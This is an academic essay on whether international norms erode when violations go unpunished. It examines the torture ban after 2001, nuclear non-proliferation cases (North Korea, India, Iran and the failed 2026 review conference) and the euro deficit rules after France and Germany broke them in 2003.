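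### Whether norms die

*Why Some Norms Disappear?* (Panke and Petersohn 2012) comes much closer to the case for punishment. As Deitelhoff and Zimmermann summarize it, a norm starts to erode when states actively violate it and nobody sanctions them, and it disappears when the new practice no longer counts as non-compliance. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann object that the case studies don't investigate that final step. The omission is important because that step distinguishes a norm that has disappeared from one that is often violated.

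In *Norm challenges and norm death*, a follow-up with six case studies, Panke and Petersohn (2016) found that challengers contest a norm by not complying with it when it isn't part of an international negotiating system. This makes sense because a government that can propose an amendment at next year's meeting has less need to break the rule. The finding also suggests that an unpunished defection should do more harm where there is no such meeting.

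In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: those against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the norm that states should declare war before fighting. They concluded that each had become obsolete, changed its form or given way to another norm. In their view, norms can survive even high levels of non-compliance because they belong to larger structures of related norms. However, they count a norm as dead only if it no longer exists in any form, so a norm could survive by their definition even if it no longer restrained anybody.

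In the Second World War, Germany and the United States both sank merchant ships without warning, and Britain ordered the same in some waters. The Nuremberg judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare, but they declined to base his sentence on those breaches, citing the British order and American practice in the Pacific. They still called the conduct a breach, so the norm wasn't dead by Panke and Petersohn's test, but it had become almost impossible to enforce because the judges' own side had broken it too.

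### The torture ban after 2001

The ban on torture is a hard test for all of these accounts because the United States, its most powerful supporter, broke it, and US officials mostly escaped punishment. The UN Convention against Torture (1984) allows no exceptions, even in war. The United States said in its first report to the convention's monitoring committee, in 1999, that no exceptional circumstances could justify torture.

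After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA ran a secret programme of kidnapping, detention and torture that held at least 119 prisoners. Government lawyers prepared a legal defence in memos written between August 2002 and September 2003. They argued that the Geneva Conventions didn't cover the conflict in Afghanistan, and they defined torture in a way that allowed the government's preferred interrogation methods. They also claimed that the president could override domestic and international law. The Justice Department withdrew the memos in 2004, but the abuse continued until late 2007. Throughout, the government publicly said that it did not torture.

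That denial looked like a dispute over how the norm applied, but *Breaking the Ban* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) calls the policy "covert validity contestation" because the memos in effect justified exceptions to a norm whose core is that it allows no exceptions.

McKeown, in *Norm regress*, argued that senior officials in the Bush administration had set out to reshape the ban on torture, and that the ban was slowly dying. He maintained that a public challenge always leaves a norm weaker, even if its defenders restore most of its force. On his account, the officials reversed the tactics of the campaign against landmines by turning a humanitarian issue into a security one. A sympathetic review, Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), called for a clearer account of the effect he presumed and for evidence of which way the causation ran.

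Schmidt and Sikkink looked for that evidence in other countries. They examined whether other states still endorsed the ban on torture, how they reacted to American conduct, whether they tortured more, and whether they kept building institutions against torture.

Endorsement of the convention against torture held up fairly well. More than 120 states had ratified it by 2000 and 162 had by 2017, and none withdrew. Of the forty or so newcomers, ten refused to recognize the monitoring committee's competence and four rejected the convention's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law, a higher rate of opting out than before. But 26 countries formally objected to such reservations after 2000, whereas few had objected earlier. Institutions also kept growing. The number of states with a standing invitation to UN human rights investigators rose from 32 in 2001 to 94 in 2011.

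Schmidt and Sikkink studied reactions to the American breach using a database of 251,287 leaked American diplomatic cables. European governments objected, at first mostly in private. Concern about what would happen to prisoners delayed the deployment of Dutch troops to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years, and Finland put off ratifying an extradition treaty between the European Union and the United States until 2007. These steps did material harm to the United States, so the breach was lightly punished, although the governments seem to have acted mainly to protect themselves.

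Other governments used the American example to defend themselves. According to an EU official, Sudan borrowed the American idea of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its own actions. The Gambia detained at least 28 people after an alleged coup attempt in 2006 and tortured some of them, and the speaker of its parliament compared its policies to those at Guantánamo. In a UN debate in 2007, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba all argued that the United States had no standing to criticize anyone. By the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, such attacks confirm the ban on torture, since the governments making them treat torture as shameful. Making such an attack also takes very little effort, and a government can do it while torturing its own prisoners.

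To measure conduct, Schmidt and Sikkink used annual scores from the CIRI Human Rights Data Project, which covers 202 countries. Their version of the scale runs from 0 for no reported torture to 2 for systematic torture. The world average rose mainly between 1981 and 1990, before the American challenge, and was roughly flat after 2000. They then compared forty states that had actively helped the CIA, for example by hosting a secret prison or torturing someone on its behalf, with all the others. Before 2001 the two groups' average scores didn't differ significantly. Afterwards torture increased among the CIA's partners relative to the other states. Democratic partners were an exception, a result cited from the companion study, *Partners in Crime*.

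The finding is suggestive, but the United States didn't choose its partners at random. The jump in scores in 2006 and 2007 came mostly from countries such as Algeria, Yemen, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, which may have had their own security reasons to treat suspects more harshly. Similar averages before 2001 don't rule this out. Better reporting could also raise the scores. Schmidt and Sikkink think this explanation is weak, because a European inquiry in 2007 exposed European governments, but the scores rose almost entirely elsewhere.

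Even if the effect is real, it isn't quite imitation of an unpunished defector, because these states took part in the programme themselves. Schmidt and Sikkink think that these states took working with the CIA as permission for further abuse. States that did not take part showed no comparable change. This is some evidence against a general cascade, and it suggests that a defector does most damage to a norm when it recruits others.

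Punishment also matters more in this case than it first appears. Many officials who resisted American policy did so because they feared prosecution or trouble with their own voters. In 2004 an Irish official warned that government lawyers might have to find Ireland in breach of the torture conventions if planes that carried prisoners on another leg of their journey stopped at Shannon airport. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence in 2009 for a kidnapping in Milan, and the European Court of Human Rights later ordered Poland to pay $250,000 to two men whom the CIA had tortured there. The ban held best where accomplices expected to answer for their conduct, so it is a poor example of a norm that survives without enforcement.

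Legal rulings also clarified the ban on torture. The UN committee found that both Israel and the United States had violated it during counter-terrorism operations. According to Lesch, the committee then issued a general comment reinforcing that the ban is absolute. The damage was probably greater inside the United States, where public opinion moved towards accepting torture. President Obama ended the practice but did not try to hold anyone accountable, and Schmidt and Sikkink blame this for some of the norm's continuing weakness there and elsewhere.

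### When a penalty becomes a price

Enforcement may have helped to preserve the torture ban, but Brewster (2013) argues in *Pricing Compliance* that formal penalties can also weaken a norm. She borrows a distinction between a sanction, which punishes a breach without excusing it, and a fine, which sets a price for it. Once a treaty specifies a remedy, other states may come to regard a government as cooperative if it breaks the rule but accepts the remedy.

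Suppose that trawling the reef would earn Arland $10 million a year, but the resulting distrust would cost it $12 million, so it stays away. The ten states then agree that anyone who fishes must pay $4 million a year in compensation. If Arland now fishes and pays, the others think it has behaved acceptably, and distrust costs it only $3 million. Fishing now earns Arland $10 million and costs it $7 million in total, so it fishes. The formal penalty has made defection profitable because it reduced the informal penalty by more than the $4 million it added.

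A remedy is most likely to suggest to observers that a duty is not serious when it is too small to deter, for instance when it covers only future harm. World Trade Organization remedies generally cover only future harm. The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in March 2002, lost the case and lifted them in December 2003, before anyone retaliated. Its steel industry had received about 21 months of protection without any formal penalty. A remedy that takes away the whole gain, or adds punitive damages, can instead persuade observers that the duty is serious.

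Brewster thinks governments often choose low remedies deliberately, because states may promise more if they know they can break a promise in an emergency and face only a small penalty. This may make sense for tariffs, where money can compensate exporters for much of the harm, but it would be terrible for torture. Her argument also depends on what observers believe about a treaty, which is hard to measure, and she develops it mainly for trade and investment.

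A penalty can therefore weaken a duty that might have survived silence or condemnation, and counting penalties is not enough to tell whether others have defended a norm. Here is what each theory predicts when nobody imposes a penalty, with an observation that would count against it.

| Theory | After an unpunished defection | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games (Axelrod, Keohane) | Others expect less punishment, and the most tempted defect | Tempted states keep complying |
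| Depth (Downs and colleagues) | Little change in shallow agreements, more in deep ones | Deep agreements hold without any threat of retaliation |
| Thresholds (Schelling, Granovetter) | Either very little or a cascade, depending on who is ready to follow | Later defectors ignore how many others have defected |
| Reputation (Guzman, Brunk) | Distrust of the defector, perhaps spreading to other agreements | Partners trust it as before |
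| Managerial (Chayes and Chayes) | Little change if the state couldn't comply and gets help | Capable states defect on purpose, and others follow |
| Legal and constructivist (Kratochwil and Ruggie, *Nicaragua*) | The norm holds while states condemn or excuse the act | Conduct worsens although the excuses continue |
| Type of dispute (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann) | Erosion if the dispute turns to validity or becomes permanent | Norms erode during brief application disputes |
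| Norm death (Panke and Petersohn) | Violations spread until nobody calls them violations | Violations stay isolated |
| Resilience (Percy and Sandholtz) | The norm may change its form but rarely dies | The norm vanishes while its subject still matters |
| Pricing (Brewster) | Less damage than if the defector had paid a low fixed price | Low fixed prices leave the sense of duty intact |

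## Nuclear non-proliferation and whether violations breed violations

Nuclear weapons should show contagion more clearly than torture does, because reciprocity is much stronger in arms control than in human rights.

The main agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the five promise to pursue disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

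The non-nuclear members also make a promise to each other, and reciprocity is strongest there. Kaplow's 2013 working paper, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, cites a 1962 UN survey in which most of the 62 governments that replied said they would give up the right to nuclear weapons only if their neighbours did too.

Kaplow builds his theory on thresholds like those in Schelling's and Granovetter's models, but adds that states can't see how many others are complying. When a state joins a treaty, it guesses how many will comply from the treaty's design, especially its inspections, then revises that guess depending on whether violations come to light. Kaplow calls this history the treaty's track record, and he expects a bad one to produce more violations. But he thinks a country with no enemies, or with no uranium and few engineers, may comply however many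 others cheat.

### Kaplow's test

Kaplow tested this on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, leaving out the five recognised nuclear states. His simplest model has 5,662 observations, each covering one country in one year. He counts a member as a violator in any year it had a nuclear weapons programme, and ignores lesser breaches such as late paperwork. Sixteen states outside the five had programmes at some point after 1968, and nine of them were NPT members for at least part of that time.

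His predictor is the number of violators in a given year minus the number three years earlier. If three members had programmes in 1975 and five had them in 1978, the value for 1978 is +2. He then used logit models, which estimate how a predictor changes the odds of an event. Here the odds are the probability that a member has a weapons programme divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising the number e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change:

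| Other factors in the model | Coefficient | Odds after one more violator |
|---|---|---|
| Only time with and without a programme | 0.697 | 2.0 times as high |
| Also inspections, wealth, nuclear assistance, recent wars, rivals and allies | 0.735 | 2.1 times as high |
| Also the degree of democracy | 0.640 | 1.9 times as high |

One more violator therefore roughly doubles the odds that a state has a programme. This raises a 1 per cent chance to only about 2 per cent, but a one-in-three chance to one in two. Kaplow's own estimates also show a larger effect among members that resemble past violators. For them, a shift from a slightly improving track record to a slightly worsening one raises the probability of a programme by about 25 percentage points, while for most other members the probability barely changes.

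A fourth model lets the effect of the track record depend on how many members accept full inspections. Kaplow leaves out members with a "small quantities protocol", which for decades excused states that declared little nuclear material from most checks. The track record has no significant effect where few members accept full inspections, but it can have a large one where at least about a quarter do. By his coefficients, one more violator multiplies the odds by about 1.8 when a quarter accept them and by about 4.5 when 40 per cent do. Kaplow's explanation is that a clean record is little evidence of compliance without inspections.

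However, the share of members under inspection mostly grew over time, so this model also compares earlier decades with later ones. Something other than inspections might have made states more sensitive to each other's programmes in the later decades.

*Compliance*, a chapter of Kaplow's book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), keeps the working paper's main claim and again supports it with statistics on members' weapons programmes. It also draws on Japan's repeated reconsideration of nuclear weapons. The chapter starts from the broader premise that every member is willing to comply only as long as others do, whereas the working paper allows for members that would comply regardless. The working paper addresses fears that the treaty was in decline and describes how an institution can spiral into irrelevance, while the book aims to explain a "surprising success". The same mechanism can produce either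 outcome, because years without a violation should make states more confident that others will comply.

Japan's history partly fits the theory. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, secret Japanese commissions studied nuclear options into the early 1970s, and officials warned Washington that further tests by India or others might push Japan towards a bomb. But Japan ratified the NPT in 1976 after concluding that American nuclear protection served it better than a bomb, and that protection seems to have been the deciding factor.

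### Doubts about the numbers

There are only nine violators, and the thousands of observations make the sample look larger than it is. In the main models, the predictor has the same value for every member in a given year, so there are only 43 yearly values, and neighbouring ones overlap. Kaplow's standard errors allow for similarities between observations of the same country in different years, but not for shocks that hit many countries in the same year. The results are probably less certain than they appear. Scholars also disagree about when some programmes began and ended, although Kaplow gets similar results with a rival list of dates.

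Several programmes may have had a common cause. In the early 1970s the United States was leaving Vietnam and making peace with China, which gave South Korea and Taiwan reason to doubt American protection. Both were pursuing a nuclear weapons capability in that decade. Kaplow controls for formal alliances with nuclear states, but an alliance can remain formally in place after confidence in it collapses. The same problem arises in the 1990s, when no country started a nuclear weapons programme and 51 states joined the NPT. A strong track record may have helped, but so may the end of the Cold War.

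Kaplow tried to rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that states arm because a dangerous neighbour is arming. The association he found holds when he controls for rivals' programmes. NPT members also respond to the track record much more than non-members do, although a neighbour's bomb should frighten both.

A more technical problem is that the predictor may include a state's own programme, since Kaplow doesn't say that he leaves it out. Suppose four members have had programmes for years and Arland starts a fifth. The count rises from four to five, so the predictor is +1 for three years, and in those years Arland has a programme. This would produce an association between a worsening track record and violation even though no state had reacted to another. In one check, Kaplow counts only violations outside the state's region, which should exclude its own, and the coefficient stays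 positive and significant. Double counting therefore can't explain the whole association, but Kaplow doesn't give the size of that coefficient, so a doubling of the odds may be too high an estimate.

Secrecy creates another difficulty, because governments can't react to programmes they haven't heard of. Kaplow reran the test on the assumption that poorer states, or states without a nuclear ally, learn of a programme only after five years, and the result held. He thinks secrecy would, if anything, hide part of the true effect. That follows only if learning of one violation leads states to commit another. If states tended to cheat at the same time as others whose cheating they didn't know about, a shared cause would be more likely.

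The predictor counts violations whether or not anyone punished them, which is the test's biggest limitation for the question of punishment. Kaplow replies that harsh responses are rare, and that a punished violation would encourage compliance and so make his estimates too low. The second point is reasonable if punishment deters. If harsh responses are rare, most of the violations in his data didn't meet one, so the data are relevant here. But he doesn't compare punished violations with unpunished ones. His test is decent evidence that violations cluster in time among the few states likely to consider a bomb. It is weaker evidence that one violation causes the next, and it can't show whether punishing the first would have prevented the second.

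### North Korea left and paid for it

Kaplow's measure largely excludes two well-known cases, India and North Korea, because it counts only members with weapons programmes. India never joined the treaty. North Korea left in 2003, which should have lowered the number of violators and made the treaty's track record look better.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, it announced its withdrawal. The treaty allows this with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised a country's supreme interests. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and new reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea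 declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, saying that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

The other parties have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Even a valid withdrawal would not excuse the weapons work the country did as a member, so the case involves both a breach and a disputed exit.

The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It first imposed them in 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, and tightened them as the country carried out five more tests by 2017. By then the Council had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and capped oil imports. North Korea lost a large amount of trade but kept its weapons. Enforcement then weakened, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored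 the sanctions.

No other state has left the treaty since North Korea did, not even South Korea or Japan, which had the most to fear from North Korean missiles. The only weapons programme in Kaplow's data that began in the 2000s was Syria's, which started in 2001, before North Korea left. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, perhaps partly because it feared an American attack like the one on Iraq.

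Sanctions may have helped by showing how much building a bomb would hurt a trading nation's economy. The United States also worked hard to reassure its allies. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that his country might acquire nuclear weapons if the threat grew. That April the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. This suggests that protecting the states most likely to copy a defector can matter as much as punishing the defector.

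Kaplow's models complicate that conclusion a little, because members with a nuclear-armed ally were more likely to have a weapons programme. This may be because nuclear powers make alliances with countries in danger, which are also the countries that most want a bomb. It is hard to say whether North Korea's neighbours stayed in the treaty because they would face sanctions if they armed or because they had protection without arming.

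### India stayed outside and gained

India has not violated the NPT, but it has done what the treaty is meant to prevent. It exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada suspended its nuclear supply agreements and wrote stricter rules. Seven exporting countries also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports. From 1992 the group's rules required buyers outside the five nuclear states to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. India refused, so it lost access to much of the world nuclear market.

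Later penalties did not last as long. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States imposed economic sanctions on both, then waived nearly all of them by the end of the year. The weak international response led Japan, among others, to question how strong the non-proliferation regime was.

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under strong American pressure, exempted India from the inspection requirement. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection and continue its voluntary halt to testing, but it kept its weapons and kept its military facilities closed. India thus obtained, without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the civilian nuclear trade that the treaty's members had received partly in return for renouncing the bomb.

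No member left the treaty to copy India, as some should have if states simply imitated whoever did well. One reason is that India's position was almost impossible to copy. India had never joined, it had spent more than thirty years under restrictions, and the United States wanted it as a partner against China. A member that left in 2009 to build a bomb could expect to be treated like North Korea long before anyone offered it India's terms.

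The Indian exemption eroded the suppliers' rule against trading with states that refuse full inspections much more than the ban on acquiring weapons. Pakistan, which had the best claim to be in the same position as India, asked for a similar exemption and didn't get one. China then went ahead with new reactors for Pakistan, arguing that an older agreement covered them, although several other suppliers disagreed. The Indian exemption was hardly the only reason, since China had long been Pakistan's nuclear supplier. But it made objections harder to sustain, because the United States had just obtained an exception for its own partner.

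### Hiding a violation to protect the treaty

If violations encourage more violations, a government that wants to preserve the treaty may prefer that they stay secret. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson examined this possibility in 2018, using a formal model and declassified American documents.

Carnegie and Carson's model has three states. State A may secretly break the rule. The enforcer can see whether A has cheated, but state B can't. If A cheats, the enforcer either reveals the violation or hides it. If the enforcer reveals it, A can stop and escape punishment, or continue and be punished. B then decides whether to cheat too. Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why news of A's cheating might change B's mind. A's weapons may threaten B directly, or B may conclude that cheating is common and less disgraceful than it had thought.

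Suppose state B loses 6 units by arming if state A is innocent and gains 4 by arming if A is cheating. B should arm only if it thinks the chance that A is cheating is above 60 per cent. If the enforcer reveals a weapons programme in A that it can't stop, B knows that A is cheating and arms. If the enforcer hides the programme and B thinks the chance of cheating is 40 per cent, B keeps complying. The enforcer should therefore hide a violation if A won't give way and B would arm only if it knew about the violation. It should reveal the violation if exposure would make A stop, or if B would comply anyway.

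This strategy makes silence less reassuring. If the enforcer always revealed what it saw, B could take silence as proof that A was innocent. Once B suspects that the enforcer hides the worst cases, B has to guess how likely it is that A is cheating. If that estimate rises to 70 per cent, B arms even if A has no programme. The enforcer can't easily promise to reveal everything, because it will again be tempted to hide a case it can't reverse.

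Carnegie and Carson found that the United States hid what it knew about the nuclear programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case officials doubted that they could stop the programme and feared that other countries would follow. By 1969 American intelligence had concluded that Israel possessed a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger argued that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce the weapon. Officials worried about Egypt and Syria, but also about distant countries that had not yet joined the NPT.

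The United States did the opposite with South Korea in 1975. It expected pressure to work, so it alerted nuclear suppliers, leaked news of the programme to the press and threatened to cut loans and military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. US officials didn't expect Brazil to give way, but they publicised its nuclear work too because they saw little risk that other countries would react by building weapons. The Brazilian case counts against the idea that the United States hid programmes mainly to avoid looking powerless.

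Friendship is harder to rule out as an explanation. Carnegie and Carson point out that India and Iraq weren't American allies, but the United States was helping Iraq against Iran in the 1980s, and it needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan. They concede that such motives may have played some part in Pakistan's case. The documents are also better evidence of what American officials feared than of what other governments would have done. West Germany's chancellor mentioned a possible Israeli bomb when discussing his country's options, but West Germany never built a bomb.

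The findings also matter for Kaplow's test, because Iraq was an NPT member and he counts it as a violator from long before most governments knew what it was doing. When inspectors uncovered the full programme after the 1991 Gulf War, some of it next to sites they had been visiting, many experts thought the inspection system had lost its credibility. Members responded by giving inspectors wider powers. Iraq's concealment may have delayed a reaction by other states, but it also delayed these reforms.

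### Iran and the failed conference of 2026

Iran, unlike India, is a party to the NPT. After the IAEA's governing board found it in non-compliance with its inspection agreement, other states punished it far more severely than anyone had punished India. The United States and Israel bombed its inspected nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking the country again in February 2026. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, although Russia and China dispute that this was legally valid.

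The bombing is difficult to treat as enforcement of the treaty, because Israel isn't a party and neither the IAEA nor the Security Council had authorised the attacks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, several governments called them contrary to international law and the principles of the NPT. Iran suffered most of this harm while it was still a member. In the repeated game, punishment deters only if violators expect worse treatment than states that comply. A government that expects an attack whether or not it complies has less reason to stay in a treaty and admit inspectors.

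Iran's parliament drew roughly that conclusion. During the twelve-day war of 2025, 221 of the 223 members present voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, according to Al-Manar's *نواب إيرانيون يطالبون بإدراج مشاريع الانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*. The United States later complained that Iran was keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, as Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* reported. The attacks damaged buildings that might have served a weapons programme, but they also led to inspectors losing some of their access. By Kaplow's reasoning, this makes it harder for other members to learn from Iran's conduct, whether it complies or not.

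The members met in New York in April and May 2026 for the eleventh of the conferences that are supposed to review the treaty every five years. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the breakdown mainly to a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted that the document criticize Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

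The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had tried to save the text by cutting whatever divided the members. The first draft described the findings against Iran at length, but the last draft had only the disputed sentence, in brackets. He also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons, apparently because Russia objected. Russia, China and Iran blocked an attempt to agree at least on better procedures for future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

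A norm is in trouble when states stop calling violations violations. Members' own speeches are better evidence of whether this is happening than the conference's final draft, which no longer mentioned North Korea, because the conference decides by consensus and an accused state and its friends can veto the wording. In their speeches, the European Union, Japan and South Korea continued to criticise or express concern about North Korea's programme, and Britain called on Iran to return to full compliance. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) found that verbal support for the treaty remained strong but that governments did little to follow it up.

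The earlier failures also weaken the case for blaming Iran alone. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes. That might make it easier to agree on a document, but partly because the document would leave out the violations that worry members most.

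Many non-nuclear states complain instead that the five recognised nuclear states have failed to disarm. The American-Russian treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026, and Flatoff and Kimball report that the five states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Kaplow's predictor doesn't include this failure to disarm, because he studies only the promise not to build new arsenals. Non-nuclear states may still consider it when deciding whether the bargain is worth keeping.

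By late 2026 Iran had not left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its lawmakers had registered ten proposals for withdrawal, but it still officially renounced nuclear weapons, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. In November the state broadcaster Press TV was still covering the campaign, in *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). The chairman of the parliament's national security committee said that members would urgently pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided on it. A foreign ministry spokesman replied that the leadership had made no such decision and that Iran would meet its obligations while it remained a party, as Vesti Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте* reported.

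## The European deficit rules after France and Germany broke them in 2003

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets no penalty for a member that builds a bomb, the euro's deficit rules specify penalties as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). The governments that created the euro have never imposed one for an excessive deficit.

The European deficit rules are in the Maastricht Treaty and the Stability and Growth Pact, which consists of two EU regulations and a resolution, all from 1997. Governments should keep their annual deficits within 3 per cent of GDP and their debts within 60 per cent, or bring larger debts down fast enough. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, explain that a government in a currency union can overspend and leave the other members to bear part of the cost. Germany pushed hardest for the Pact, partly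 because many people feared that discipline would fade once countries joined the euro.

The limits are fairly arbitrary. Afflatet (2016), in *Deficit Policy within the Framework of the Stability and Growth Pact*, traces the 3 per cent deficit limit to 1981, when President François Mitterrand asked the French finance ministry for a simple rule. The French deficit was then about 2.6 per cent of GDP, and a limit of 2 per cent would have required painful cuts, so two officials proposed 3 per cent. The debt limit of 60 per cent of GDP follows if nominal GDP grows by 5 per cent a year, because a constant deficit eventually brings debt to about the deficit divided by the growth rate. With growth of 2 per cent, the same deficit would lead to a debt of about 150 per cent. Afflatet calculates that before the financial crisis Ireland could have run average deficits of 6.8 per cent and stayed under the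 debt limit, while slow-growing Germany would have had to stay within 1.4 per cent.

### The steps towards a fine

In 2003 the excessive deficit procedure had five main steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reports on a country that exceeds a limit and recommends action to the Council, where the member states' finance ministers vote.
2. The Council decides whether the deficit is excessive. If it is, the government gets up to four months to act, and normally has to correct the deficit by the following year.
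3. If the government does too little, the Council can give it formal notice to take specific measures.
4. If the government ignores the notice, the Council can demand a deposit that earns no interest.
5. If the deficit is still excessive two years later, the deposit becomes a fine.

The first four steps were supposed to take ten months. The first deposit was 0.2 per cent of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which the deficit exceeded 3 per cent, up to a total of 0.5 per cent. Only euro countries could receive a notice or a fine, and a notice needed a two-thirds majority of the other euro countries.

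Ministers therefore judged governments whose position they might soon share. Otmar Issing, a former chief economist of the European Central Bank, described this as potential sinners passing judgment on actual ones (cited in Eyraud, Gaspar and Poghosyan, *Fiscal Politics in the Euro Area*, 2017).

### The vote of November 2003

The Council found Germany's deficit excessive in January 2003. In May the Commission accepted that Germany had adopted savings worth almost 1 per cent of GDP, and the procedure against it paused. The Council found France's deficit excessive in June. By autumn the Commission had concluded that France had taken no effective action and that Germany's measures were inadequate. It recommended that the Council give notice to both, the last step before the Council could require them to make a deposit.

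On 25 November the Council voted on these recommendations and did not reach the required majority. It then adopted "conclusions" that suspended both procedures as long as the two governments kept a promise to bring their deficits below 3 per cent by 2005. The Commission had proposed the same deadline but wanted France to cut its underlying deficit by 1 per cent of GDP in 2004 and Germany by 0.8 per cent. The Council asked for 0.8 per cent from France and 0.6 per cent from Germany. Dutzler and Hable infer from this small gap that most ministers objected mainly to coming so close to a sanction. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain opposed the suspension.

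The French and German governments argued that the Pact was too rigid, and they wanted to change what counted towards the deficit. Germany suggested leaving out its payments to the EU, and France its military spending. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, later said that meeting the limit would have required €20 billion of cuts while he was already pushing through unpopular reforms. With a deficit of 4.2 per cent, Germany would have had to make a first deposit of 0.32 per cent of GDP, or roughly €7 billion. This was less than the cuts, so even a guaranteed penalty might not have changed Schröder's mind.

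The Commission sued the Council, and the European Court of Justice ruled partly for each side in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004). The judges couldn't annul the failed vote, because a vote without a majority produces no decision. They did annul the Council's conclusions, because the Council had replaced its own earlier recommendations with the two governments' promises, and had done so without a new proposal from the Commission. Ministers could therefore let a procedure stall, but they couldn't replace it with one of their own. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, noted that the ruling seemed to leave ministers free to ignore the Commission. According to Barthelemy (2004), in *Court Annuls EU Ministers’ Deficit Decision*, the Commission's president said the ruling confirmed the role of the Pact, while Germany praised its flexibility.

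In 2005 the governments, including those of France and Germany, rewrote the rules that the two countries had broken. They agreed to take more account of the economic cycle when judging a budget, and Afflatet reports that a country could now have up to five years to correct its deficit. The American economist Martin Feldstein thought the changes removed any restraint on individual countries.

### Whether other governments followed

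Twelve countries used the euro in 2003. Afflatet (2017), in *Deficit Policy within the Framework of the Stability and Growth Pact*, the journal version of his earlier paper, lists their budget balances as a percentage of GDP. These are the seven that exceeded the limit at least once between 1999 and 2007 (a minus sign means a deficit):

| | Germany | France | Italy | Portugal | Greece | Netherlands | Austria | Number above 3% |
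|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −3.1 | no data | 0.4 | −2.3 | 1 |
| 2000 | 1.1 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −3.3 | −3.7 | 2.0 | −1.7 | 2 |
| 2001 | −3.1 | −1.5 | −3.1 | −4.8 | −4.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 4 |
| 2002 | −3.8 | −3.1 | −3.1 | −3.4 | −4.8 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 5 |
| 2003 | −4.2 | −4.1 | −3.6 | −3.7 | −5.6 | −3.1 | −1.5 | 6 |
| 2004 | −3.8 | −3.6 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.5 | −1.7 | −4.4 | 6 |
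| 2005 | −3.3 | −2.9 | −4.4 | −6.5 | −5.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 | 4 |
| 2006 | −1.6 | −2.3 | −3.4 | −4.6 | −5.7 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| 2007 | 0.2 | −2.7 | −1.6 | −3.1 | −6.5 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 2 |

The number of countries over the deficit limit rose before the vote and fell from 2005 onward. The twelve countries exceeded the limit 17 times out of a possible 48 from 2000 to 2003, and 15 times from 2004 to 2007. France met its 2005 deadline, and Germany missed it by a year.

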